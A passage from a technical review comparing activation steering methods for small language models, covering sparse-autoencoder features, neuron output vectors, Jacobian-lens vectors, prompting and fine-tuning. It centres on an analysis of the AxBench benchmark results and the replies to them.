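The researcher also has to choose which layer to use and which tokens to average over, and these choices can have a surprisingly large effect. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) report that concepts that seem impossible to steer can become completely steerable after subtle changes to how the direction is extracted. One failed steering vector is therefore weak evidence that steering can't produce a behaviour, and any comparison in which fine-tuning beats a single vector from a single layer calls for caution.

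The kind of contrast used to extract a vector also matters. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for risk-taking from four open-weight models in nine ways. Some vectors came from instructions, some from the model's own decisions in a task, and some from descriptions of a personality. Largely separate directions controlled what a model said about its appetite for risk and how much risk it took. A vector extracted from texts in which a speaker claims to be cautious could therefore make the model claim to be cautious without changing how much risk it takes.

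### Choosing an SAE feature by its label

An SAE supplies thousands of directions in advance, so nobody has to write contrasting texts for each new concept. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, lets users search for a feature by its label, set its strength and see how the output changes. In an example from Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, amplifying a California feature makes the model name Sacramento as the capital of Texas. The instructions include a tip to search the later layers.

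The tip makes sense because labels usually come from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so they describe when the encoder activates the feature. Steering adds the decoder's direction, not the encoder's, and its effect depends on the later layers.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that the text that activates a feature can be very different from the text the model writes when that feature is amplified. One feature in layer 8 is active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as though continuing from "primary". This makes sense because an early feature that detects a word serves partly to help predict the next word, and "primary" is rarely followed by itself.

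At a suitable strength, a feature in layer 22 made the model continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess. But its activations had no apparent connection to hair, so a search by activating texts would have missed it.

### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues define two scores to separate these cases. Both use a list of the 20 tokens that the feature would promote most if its decoder direction went straight to the output, skipping the layers in between. To make the list, they normalise the direction as the model would after its last layer and compare it with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. This method is called the logit lens.

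For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and note the token where it peaks in each. If T is the set of these tokens, then

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are on the list) / (number of tokens in T)

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82. The "hair" feature has a score of zero.

The output score comes from an experiment on the model. The software runs a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and adds to the feature ten times the strength of the most active feature. It then finds the token from the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

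P = (1 − r/V) p

S_out = P(with amplification) − P(without)

The factor in brackets is usually close to 1. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a token ranked hundredth has a factor of 0.9996. In practice, the output score is therefore the probability of one listed token when the feature is pushed strongly. The score is 0.81 for the "hair" feature and 0.000005 for the "primary" feature.

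Arad and colleagues computed both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and, for comparison, Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both, and very few features scored high on both. Those few were not very useful for steering either, since they tended to produce words that often accompany the concept. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

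Selecting features by output score improved steering considerably. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts while steering with each feature and counted the tokens from that feature's list. Texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 such tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across features with an output score above 0.9. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the features and raised the average by about 0.4, while removing the same number at random made no significant difference. Part of the gain comes from working in later layers, where the average was about 0.8 even without selection.

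There is some circularity in this result, because the list that defines the output score also defines success. A better test is *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering in which a language model judges the text. On Gemma-2-9B, requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.29 to 0.55 out of 2 at layer 20, and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. That is an improvement of 1.9 times and 1.2 times. (Arad and colleagues speak of two to three times, but they are comparing with the lower scores that *AxBench* had reported for SAEs, not with their own unfiltered run.)

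Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Each concept in the test comes with one SAE feature, so discarding the feature discards the concept as well. The filtered average therefore covers only the concepts that SAEs steer well, while fine-tuning has to attempt them all. If someone needs a particular behaviour and the only matching feature has an output score near zero, the filter gives them nothing but an early warning. The warning takes only one run of the model per feature, but it can be wrong. A feature for sarcasm might make hundreds of words slightly more likely, and the score would then miss its effect.

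### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

A better SAE might have features whose labels predict their effects. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* They trained 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and the larger Gemma-2-9B. Each set of 30 covered five SAE designs at six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active features per token.

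For interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions. For steering, Wang, Hu and colleagues took 100 features per SAE and ten instructions, and tried six strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the steering score is the harmonic mean:

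score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any mark is zero, the score is zero, so a feature cannot score well if it fills the answer with its concept but ruins the sentence.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the more interpretable SAE steers better in every pair, −1 if it steers worse in every pair, and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across all 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.30. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

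| SAEs compared | Kendall's τ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.22 | −0.06 to 0.48 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-9B (for comparison) | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.53 |
| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.87 |
| About 520 active features per token | −0.22 | −0.59 to 0.16 |

The relation is real but weak, and for Gemma-2-2B alone it could be zero. It is clearest among the sparsest SAEs. Because the table compares whole SAEs by their average scores, it doesn't directly show that, within one SAE, a feature with a reliable label steers no better than one with a vague label.

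Wang, Hu and colleagues then proposed their own test for choosing features. They amplify a feature and measure the change in

C = −(1/k) Σ log p

where the sum runs over the k most likely next tokens. A large change in either direction marks a promising feature. Unlike the output score, this measure needs no list of words, so it doesn't favour features that promote one particular token. Selecting features this way gave steering scores 52.5% higher, on average over the three models, than selecting by output score.

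After this selection, the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the most effective features. They may be right, but part of the drop could be a statistical effect. When only good features remain, the SAEs probably differ less in how well they steer, so noise affects their ranking more. Either way, testing what a feature does is a better way to choose it than relying on how neatly someone can describe it.

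### When the label is wrong at another strength

Testing a feature at one strength may not be enough. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered the same features over a range of strengths, alone and together, and compared them with random directions. Their main models were the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2-2B.

One Qwen feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active where the model explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the feature was amplified to a strength of 500, the model began to talk like a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 it gave no disclaimers, although amplification should have pushed the rate toward 100%. In Gemma, suppressing a similar feature at a strength of −200 made the model speak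 as "we" instead of giving the disclaimer.

The steering strengths are high. The residual stream in the Qwen model has an average length of about 1,577 on the prompt and 840 on the answer, so a push of 500 is more than half the stream's length while the model is writing. The philosopher was fully coherent in only a minority of samples, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found no further coherent switches among the 50 top-ranked Qwen features. The Gemma case is clean, however, and its feature came from an ordinary public SAE, unlike the four-task vector that Hewitt found by gradient descent.

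The suppression experiments are more troubling, because suppression is supposed to be the safe operation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features with nearly unrelated directions, labelled philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at −500 left the recipes grammatical but replaced the ingredients with placeholder words, even though none of the labels suggests a connection to cooking.

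The damage comes from the particular directions of the three features rather than from the size of the combined change. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested this by adding random vectors that changed the length and direction of the stream by the same amount. A strict detector found placeholder text in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random vectors. Before suppressing several features, it is therefore worth testing the combination on unrelated tasks, since tests of each feature alone can all show no damage.

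They also found that the standard detectors of damage, which check for loops and abnormal length, can miss a loss of vocabulary. At some settings, the detectors flagged no degeneration even though the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. A study that relies on such detectors will understate the side effects of steering.

Labels can also be too similar to tell apart. Anthropic researchers, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, collected ten groups of three to five features with similar labels. In each group, only one feature steers the answer to a given prompt. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three candidates all appear to represent blue.

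### Using labelled texts to choose many features

Instead of reading labels, one can run the SAE on contrasting texts and keep the features whose activity differs most between the two sets. This brings back the need for examples, but not the need to trust anyone's description. Liu and colleagues compared four statistics for the purpose: the difference in average strength, the difference in how often the feature is active, a combination of both, and the mutual information between the feature and the behaviour. The steering vector is then a weighted sum of decoder directions:

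v = Σ f̄ᵢdᵢ − Σ f̄ⱼdⱼ

The left-hand sum covers the chosen features that are more active on texts with the property, and the right-hand sum covers those that are more active on texts without it. Each f̄ is the feature's average strength on the group of texts where it is more active.

Using more features helps only up to a point. On Gemma-2-2B, results rose quickly and then levelled off or fell as the number of features increased from 100 to 1,500. The ranking of features is also not very reliable. In 32 trials, Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 features and drew another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these sets beat the actual top 100.

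They blame feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one concept among several similar features. Some of these features are active often and rank high, while others rank low despite having nearly the same direction. Their remedy, neighbour-integrated selection, works down the ranking from the top. Each time it selects a feature, it also adds the features with the most similar directions from a wider pool, until the set is full. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by the neighbour's cosine similarity to the nearest main feature, so that less similar neighbours count for less.

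The table gives success rates in per cent for Gemma-2-2B, with the effect of adding neighbours after the arrow. The tasks are handling conflicts between the model's knowledge and the prompt, changing sentiment, and avoiding toxic text.

| Method | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.1 | 38.5 | 62.5 |
| Difference in means of activations, no SAE | 60.3 | 42.5 | 70.8 |
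| SAE, by average strength | 58.5 → 59.7 | 46.9 → 47.5 | 73.8 → 73.8 |
| SAE, by frequency | 58.9 → 59.5 | 47.6 → 48.4 | 72.9 → 73.3 |
| SAE, by both | 58.9 → 60.0 | 50.0 → 50.5 | 73.7 → 74.4 |
| SAE, by mutual information | 59.8 → 60.1 | 44.4 → 46.4 | 71.3 → 75.5 |

Neighbours help every time, but usually only slightly, with an average gain of about 1 percentage point on Gemma-2-2B and 1.8 on Llama-2-7B. Plain difference in means, which needs no SAE, did slightly better than all eight SAE variants on knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, but every variant beat it on the other two tasks.

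A vector made from a hundred or more features may work better than a single feature, but it also loses much of the appeal of SAEs, because nobody can say in a sentence what it amplifies.

### The model's own neurons

A researcher can also steer with an MLP neuron's output vector, the fixed vector that the neuron writes to the residual stream, in the same way as with an SAE's decoder direction. Every model already contains a large set of these vectors, so they need no extra training. Adding one at every token differs from amplifying the neuron, which would have an effect only where the neuron is active.

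Individual neurons long looked unpromising as features to change because they respond to unrelated kinds of text, but a neuron may still add the same concept in all of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that promotes the name John both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention John. In the paper's samples, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Arora and colleagues also found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

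In the second part of their November 2026 project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the words that their output vectors promote. The method therefore considers both what activates a neuron and what the neuron promotes, as the evidence above suggests it should. In open-weight models, the neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

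Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with trained tools, namely SAEs, probes and steering vectors. If neurons work as well as these tools, there is less reason to train an SAE for a single repair, but that would not show that neurons work as well as full fine-tuning.

It is also unclear how well the result carries over to small models. According to inneratom-ai, these models need a larger share of their neurons for each token, so a single neuron may have less effect. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory project of about 20 hours on Gemma-2-2B, worked directly with neurons and concluded that sparse features are helpful but not strictly necessary for limited kinds of causal analysis.

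Because the set of neurons is finite, one can also skip the descriptions and try them all. The *Neuron Persona Library* records what happened when its makers pushed each of the 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. The push was

h ← h ± α (r/‖w‖) w

where w is the neuron's output vector and r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. They started with α = 1.25 and reduced it to as little as 0.5 if the answer was incoherent. In about 4% of the 884,736 replies the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus.

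These pushes are enormous and were tested on one question. About a third of the replies under strong pushes changed when the only change was how the software grouped the runs. Still, the search selects directions entirely by their effects. Qwen3.5-0.8B has about a fifth as many neurons, so a similar search would cover about 172,000 interventions, and each run would take less compute. But a search that large seems to weaken the claim that steering needs no training, because trying that many interventions and keeping the best is a form of optimisation. A fair comparison would give fine-tuning a similar budget.

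### From words to a vector

The logit lens compares a direction with the vocabulary as if no layers came in between. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that takes the later layers into account. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian lens uses one such table J for each layer, which relates small changes in the residual stream there to changes in the final stream. *jspace-lenses*, an open replication, averages these effects over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later tokens. It then reads an activation h as

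lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(J h))

where U holds the vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary. The result is a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

The same table can run in the opposite direction, from a word to a steering vector. Let w be the vocabulary vector of the word. Leaving normalisation aside, the lens gives the word the score

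w · (J h) = (Jᵀw) · h

so for a push of a given size, the direction Jᵀw raises the score most. For example, suppose the stream has two entries, w = (1, 0), and J turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + 2h₂, h₂). The logit lens would suggest pushing along (1, 0). But the later layers convert the second entry into the word twice as effectively as the first, and Jᵀw = (1, 2) takes this into account.

In *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, Makwana (2026) similarly tried to derive steering vectors from a few words related to a concept. The experiments ran on a MacBook and used Qwen3-1.7B, for which Neuronpedia had already published a Jacobian lens. The method worked very well for simple behaviours, such as answering entirely in capitals or speaking weirdly. For complex behaviours that a few words can't express, the vectors were brittle and tended to cause hallucinations.

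That limit is built into the method. A handful of tokens can represent capital letters, but it is hard to think of any that represent "check the second step of the proof before going on". The lens also averages small effects, while steering applies large ones. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Since the result is still one table per layer, it could replace the original lens for deriving steering vectors, though better readings may not lead to better steering.

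In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand use Jacobians without reference to any words. They look for the directions at one layer that have the largest effect at a later layer, which takes about 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. This guarantees a strong effect, at least for small pushes, but someone then has to find out what the effect is. Their tests used Qwen3-14B, which is much larger than a small model.

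For capital letters, Makwana compared a vector made from a few words and a public lens with a published vector that took far more resources to fit, because it came from a copy of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned to answer in capitals. The vector made from a few words was good enough for capitals, but for behaviours without an obvious vocabulary, the examples used in fine-tuning still seem to be worth the extra resources.

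## A benchmark that includes full fine-tuning

Measuring how much the examples used in fine-tuning help requires running steering and fine-tuning on the same concepts and scoring the results in the same way. *AxBench*, from January 2025, does this with the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and, for comparison, Gemma-2-9B. It includes full fine-tuning on the smaller model, which makes it the main direct evidence on how steering with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) compares with changing every weight.

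### How the benchmark works

The task is to make the model include a given concept in its answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. The concepts are automatically generated labels of features in Gemma Scope, usually short phrases describing a type of word or subject. There are 500 concepts for each of four test sites: layers 10 and 20 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layers 20 and 31 of the 9-billion-parameter model.

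Each concept has 144 training examples, which a language model wrote for less than a cent. Half answer an instruction and include the concept, and the other half leave it out. Fine-tuning trains the model on these examples, and difference in means subtracts the model's average activations on one half from those on the other. SAE steering uses none of the examples, because each concept is the label of an SAE feature, which the software amplifies. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to include the concept, and the software puts it before the user's request.

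With each method, the model then answers ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a standard collection of instructions. For the steering methods, it does so at 14 strengths. Five of the requests are used to choose the best strength for the concept and the other five to compute the score, so a strength that did well by chance on the first five doesn't inflate the score.

A language model marks each output for concept, instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, which is zero if any mark is zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues later adopted this scoring for their SAEs.

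Two answers that Jørgensen and Hansen obtained from the 9-billion-parameter model illustrate the scoring. With an alcohol feature amplified, the model gave the correct French for "good evening" and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 1.5 overall. With a China feature amplified, the model answered a request for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

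An answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, where 0 is a failure. Every other answer scores between 1 and 2, so if a method averages S, the share of its answers that didn't fail is between S/2 and S. For example, a method that averages 0.15 has failed on at least 85% of its answers.

### The scores

The table gives the average scores. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are interventions on activations that gradient descent trains on the examples.

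| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

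On the 2-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning scored 3.6 times as high as SAE steering at layer 10 and 4.7 times as high at layer 20. At layer 20, between 36% and 71% of the fully fine-tuned model's answers scored above zero, compared with between 8% and 15% for SAE steering. Even comparing the low end of the first range with the high end of the second, full fine-tuning scored above zero more than twice as often.

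SAE steering also performed worse than difference in means, which needs the same examples as fine-tuning but no training. One advantage of an SAE is supposed to be that it doesn't need examples. But the examples for a concept cost less than a cent here, so doing without them saves very little, though running full fine-tuning on them costs much more.

Prompting did as well as any other method on the small model. Jørgensen and Hansen find this baseline a little unfair, because developers train chat models specifically to follow instructions. Still, prompting requires no access to the model's internals, and full fine-tuning did not beat it at either layer. Someone who only wants Gemma-2-2B to mention a topic has little reason to use anything other than a prompt.

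The gap between prompting and the trained methods is wider on the larger model. From 2 to 9 billion parameters, prompting's score rose by about 50% and LoReFT's by 8%, while LoRA and ReFT-r1 got slightly worse. This is possibly because the larger model follows instructions better, which helps prompting directly but helps much less with a method that learns from 144 examples. But trained methods don't have to fall behind on larger models. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a steering vector that scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B at layer 10 and 0.905 on Gemma-2-9B. In a smaller test with 100 concepts, it scored 1.102 on Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 1.060 for prompting.

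### How firm the full fine-tuning figures are

The row for full fine-tuning is based on much less evidence than the others. *AxBench* tested full fine-tuning only on the 2-billion-parameter model and on only 20 concepts, whereas it tested most methods on 500.

Storage is the likely explanation, because full fine-tuning produces a separate model for each concept. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and takes up 5.2 GB, so 500 concepts would require 2.6 TB for each layer tested. Steering vectors for the same concepts, with 2,304 numbers each, would fit in 2.3 MB.

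With five scored answers per concept, a score from 20 concepts is an average over 100 answers. If half of them score zero and the rest average 1.4, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is also about 0.7, which gives a standard error of about 0.7/√100, or 0.07. The real standard error is probably larger, because answers about the same concept tend to succeed or fail together.

The table contains a check on this. Full fine-tuning changes all the layers, so its scores in the layer 10 and layer 20 columns differ only because each layer has its own list of concepts. They are 0.637 and 0.714, a difference of 0.077, which is about as large as the estimate would suggest.

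These differences are too small to rank full fine-tuning against prompting, LoReFT or LoRA. In particular, the table does not show that full fine-tuning is worse than LoReFT. The gap between full fine-tuning and the SAE is large enough to rank them. It is 0.46 at layer 10 and 0.56 at layer 20, more than six times the estimated standard error.

### Were the SAEs at a disadvantage?

Gemma Scope's SAEs for the 2-billion model were trained on the base version, before chat training, whereas *AxBench* steered the chat version. A feature could have a slightly different effect after chat training. This mismatch probably explains little of the gap, because the scores are just as low for the 9-billion model, where Gemma Scope does have SAEs trained on the chat version, at layers 20 and 31.

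The labels are a more serious problem. If the automatic description of a feature is wrong, the judge scores the output for one concept while the software amplifies another, and the SAE gets zero for a feature that may work well.

*AxBench* includes a variant, SAE-A, that partly tests this. It uses the training examples instead of the labels to pick the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* shows how this affects detection. The score is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

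| Gemma-2-2B | Detection, layer 10 | Detection, layer 20 | Steering, layer 10 | Steering, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, feature with the matching label | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE-A, feature that best detects the concept | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| Difference in means | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.297 | 0.178 |

Choosing a better feature greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse. Bad labels therefore account for most of the SAE's weakness at detecting concepts. The difference between detection and steering fits what Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found with output scores, that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make the model write about it.

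There is better evidence that *AxBench* underrated SAEs on the 9-billion-parameter model. Even when Arad and colleagues chose features the same way, without their filter, they got 0.293 at layer 20, where *AxBench* had reported 0.191, and 0.387 at layer 31, where it had reported 0.140.

The difference may come from how the steering strength is scaled. Arad and colleagues multiply it by the activation of the most active feature on the current prompt. Wang, Hu and colleagues describe multiplying it by the chosen feature's own maximum activation, or a similar figure. If that feature never becomes very active, even the largest strength on the list could be too weak. This explanation is only a guess, but two runs of nominally the same method differ by a factor of nearly three, so the SAE row in the table does not measure the best that SAEs can do.

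### What the score leaves out

The judge's instruction score reflects whether the answer relates to the request, not whether it is correct, so a model could become much less capable without losing many points.

Bao and colleagues measured how steering affects accuracy on short versions of two standard tests, GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects). They steered Gemma-2-2B with vectors trained for *AxBench* concepts. The last two columns give the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 50 concepts.

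| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | *AxBench* score | Arithmetic | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 79.0 | 54.0 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| Trained vector, added at every token | 0.769 | 5.6 | 37.8 |
| Trained vector, added at a few prompt tokens | 0.803 | 50.3 | 51.3 |

Adding the vector at every token scores better on the benchmark than prompting, and better than the figure for full fine-tuning. But the model almost entirely loses the ability to do arithmetic, with accuracy falling by 73 percentage points. Prompting with a few words of instruction lowers accuracy on the same problems by 18 points.

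Adding a vector only at a few prompt tokens is much less harmful, but the model kept some of its arithmetic ability because the steering had partly worn off. On the arithmetic problems, whose prompts run to about 1,000 tokens, this vector got a steering score of only 0.39, compared with 0.70 for the vector added at every token.

Bao and colleagues did not run SAE steering or full fine-tuning on these two tests. So *AxBench* shows that full fine-tuning on a small model achieves more of the intended effect, but not what either method does to the model's other abilities. Full fine-tuning on 144 examples about a single topic might well damage those abilities too. The informative comparison would be at equal damage, and none exists for this benchmark.

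The harmonic mean could also reward the wrong thing. Jørgensen and Hansen print an answer in which the model, asked to calculate a 14% tip on $47.50, multiplies silver medals by gold medals and gets a price in silver medals. The judge gave the answer no marks for the concept or for fluency, so it scored zero overall, but gave it 1 out of 2 for following the instruction.

### The case for the SAEs

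Jørgensen and Hansen published the most direct reply to *AxBench* in May 2026. They argue that its SAEs did badly because the features were poorly labeled and poorly chosen, and that fixing both problems brings SAE steering close to LoRA. Their experiments use Gemma-2-9B, so they provide only indirect evidence about small models, but the method could work at any size.

They match features to tags written by people instead of asking a language model to describe the features. The tags come from posts on 11 forums of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, someone who asks about a home run might add the tag "baseball".

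For each post and each feature, the software computes the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If that share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts that the post has the tag. One can then count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), and combine them into a score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

With w = 1 this is the ordinary F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jørgensen and Hansen use a weight that depends on how common the tag is:

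w = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag, and π₀ is a constant they set to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss.

Suppose a forum has 10,000 posts, of which 100 carry the tag "baseball". Feature A predicts the tag for 60 of the tagged posts and 20 untagged ones. Feature B predicts it for 40 of the tagged posts and 2 untagged ones.

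| | TP | FP | FN | Ordinary F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Feature B | 40 | 2 | 60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

A has the higher ordinary score, but B has the higher weighted score because it is rarely active on anything other than baseball, though it misses more posts about baseball. B is a sensible choice for steering, since a feature that is also active on cricket and basketball might push the model toward sport in general.

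They then discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with very low output scores, and keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag for each forum. For steering, they clamp the feature at 20 different values between 100 and 575 and generate answers to 20 requests at each value. To choose the value, they divide the 20 requests into four groups, pick the best value on three of them, and score it on the fourth. They repeat this with ten different divisions.

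On several forums, the average score matched the LoRA figure from *AxBench*. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random features under their usual Neuronpedia labels and got scores largely consistent with the original benchmark, so an unrelated change in the set-up does not explain the improvement. They developed the method on layer 32 and seven of the forums. It worked about as well at layer 17 and on the four forums they had set aside, so they are unlikely to have overfitted it.

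### Does the reply hold up?

Jørgensen and Hansen show that SAEs can steer much better than *AxBench* suggested. Their comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing, because they didn't do any fine-tuning. They took the LoRA scores of 0.602 and 0.580 from the original paper, where LoRA had to learn different concepts at different layers.

The choice of concepts affects the results a good deal. A tag such as "baseball" or "dinosaur" is simpler than most automatic descriptions of a feature, and a model can bring dinosaurs into almost anything. When asked to name a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, for example, the steered model suggested "Dino Academy". The clearest sign that these concepts are easier is that the prompting baseline also improved, although only the labels had changed. LoRA would presumably have done better with them too. Prompting, the only other method that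 Jørgensen and Hansen ran on the same tags, still did better than the SAEs overall.

They answer part of this. If simpler labels had only made the task easier for every method, the gap between steering and prompting should have stayed the same, but it mostly closed on the score for containing the concept. They also compared the features their method selects with random ones, using the old Neuronpedia labels for both sets, and the selected features still steered better. Both results support the claim that the method finds better features, but neither helps with the comparison to LoRA.

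Selection makes the SAEs look better here, as it does with Arad and colleagues' filter. The SAEs in this experiment have about 131,000 features, and keeping the 50 best matches for a forum means testing only concepts for which the SAE has an unusually good match. *AxBench* also takes its concepts from feature labels, which already favors SAEs, but it doesn't drop the concepts on which they do badly.

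Jørgensen and Hansen also say that *AxBench* used a single strength for all features, while they chose one for each. This appears to be a misreading, since both Bao and colleagues and Wang, Hu and colleagues say that the benchmark chooses a strength separately for each vector or concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice is steadier, though, because they use fifteen answers per strength. *AxBench* picks among 14 strengths on the basis of five answers, each with one of five possible scores, so the winner will often be a matter of luck. Using more answers is a better way to use an SAE, and it is fair as long as the learning rate and number of training steps for the other method are chosen with the same care.

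LoRA is a weak baseline in this benchmark. On Gemma-2-9B, LoReFT scored 0.777 and 0.764 on the original concepts, well above LoRA. The benchmark has no full fine-tuning score for that model. On the 2-billion model, full fine-tuning tied with LoRA on one list of concepts and beat it by 0.07 on the other, a difference within the noise. Matching LoRA on Gemma-2-9B therefore doesn't show whether a method would match full fine-tuning.

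Some judging errors probably lower the SAEs' scores. Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers that plainly contained the concept, or something close to it, but scored zero for it. One, from a feature tagged "training", was a drawing of a house made of the word "hypertrophy", the muscle growth that training causes. In a small trial, Danish students tended to mark some aspects more generously than the language model judge did, but the trial gave no clear evidence that the judge favours one method over another.

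Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a kind of "controlled damage" to the model. They see its value mainly in research rather than in practical use, because amplifying a feature can confirm that its label is right. They also report that they did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct well with the SAEs available for it.

### A narrow range of useful strengths

A separate experiment on the same Llama model shows in more detail why this can be hard. It was an attempt to reproduce Golden Gate Claude, using the Eiffel Tower instead of the bridge. In that May 2024 demonstration, Anthropic amplified an SAE feature until Claude 3 Sonnet responded as though it were the Golden Gate Bridge. With 8 billion parameters, the Llama model is larger than a small model, but it is far closer to that size than Claude is.

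The feature was in layer 15 of 32, and the texts that activated it most were clearly about the Eiffel Tower. Its highest activation on ordinary text was 4.77. No single steering strength suited both test questions. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced repetitive gibberish at 11. When asked for ideas for starting a business, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11.

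A sweep over 50 requests showed the same pattern on average. Low steering strengths had no effect. The concept began to appear when the strength reached around half the typical length of that layer's activations, but fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly at the same point. At higher strengths the model wrote strings of the letter E and no longer mentioned the Eiffel Tower. The best strength was roughly twice the feature's highest natural activation. Anthropic had reported using five to ten times the maximum, which would have made the Llama model's output incoherent.

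The averages below are over 400 requests at the best strength. The judge was a different language model from the one in *AxBench*, so these averages are not directly comparable with the numbers above.

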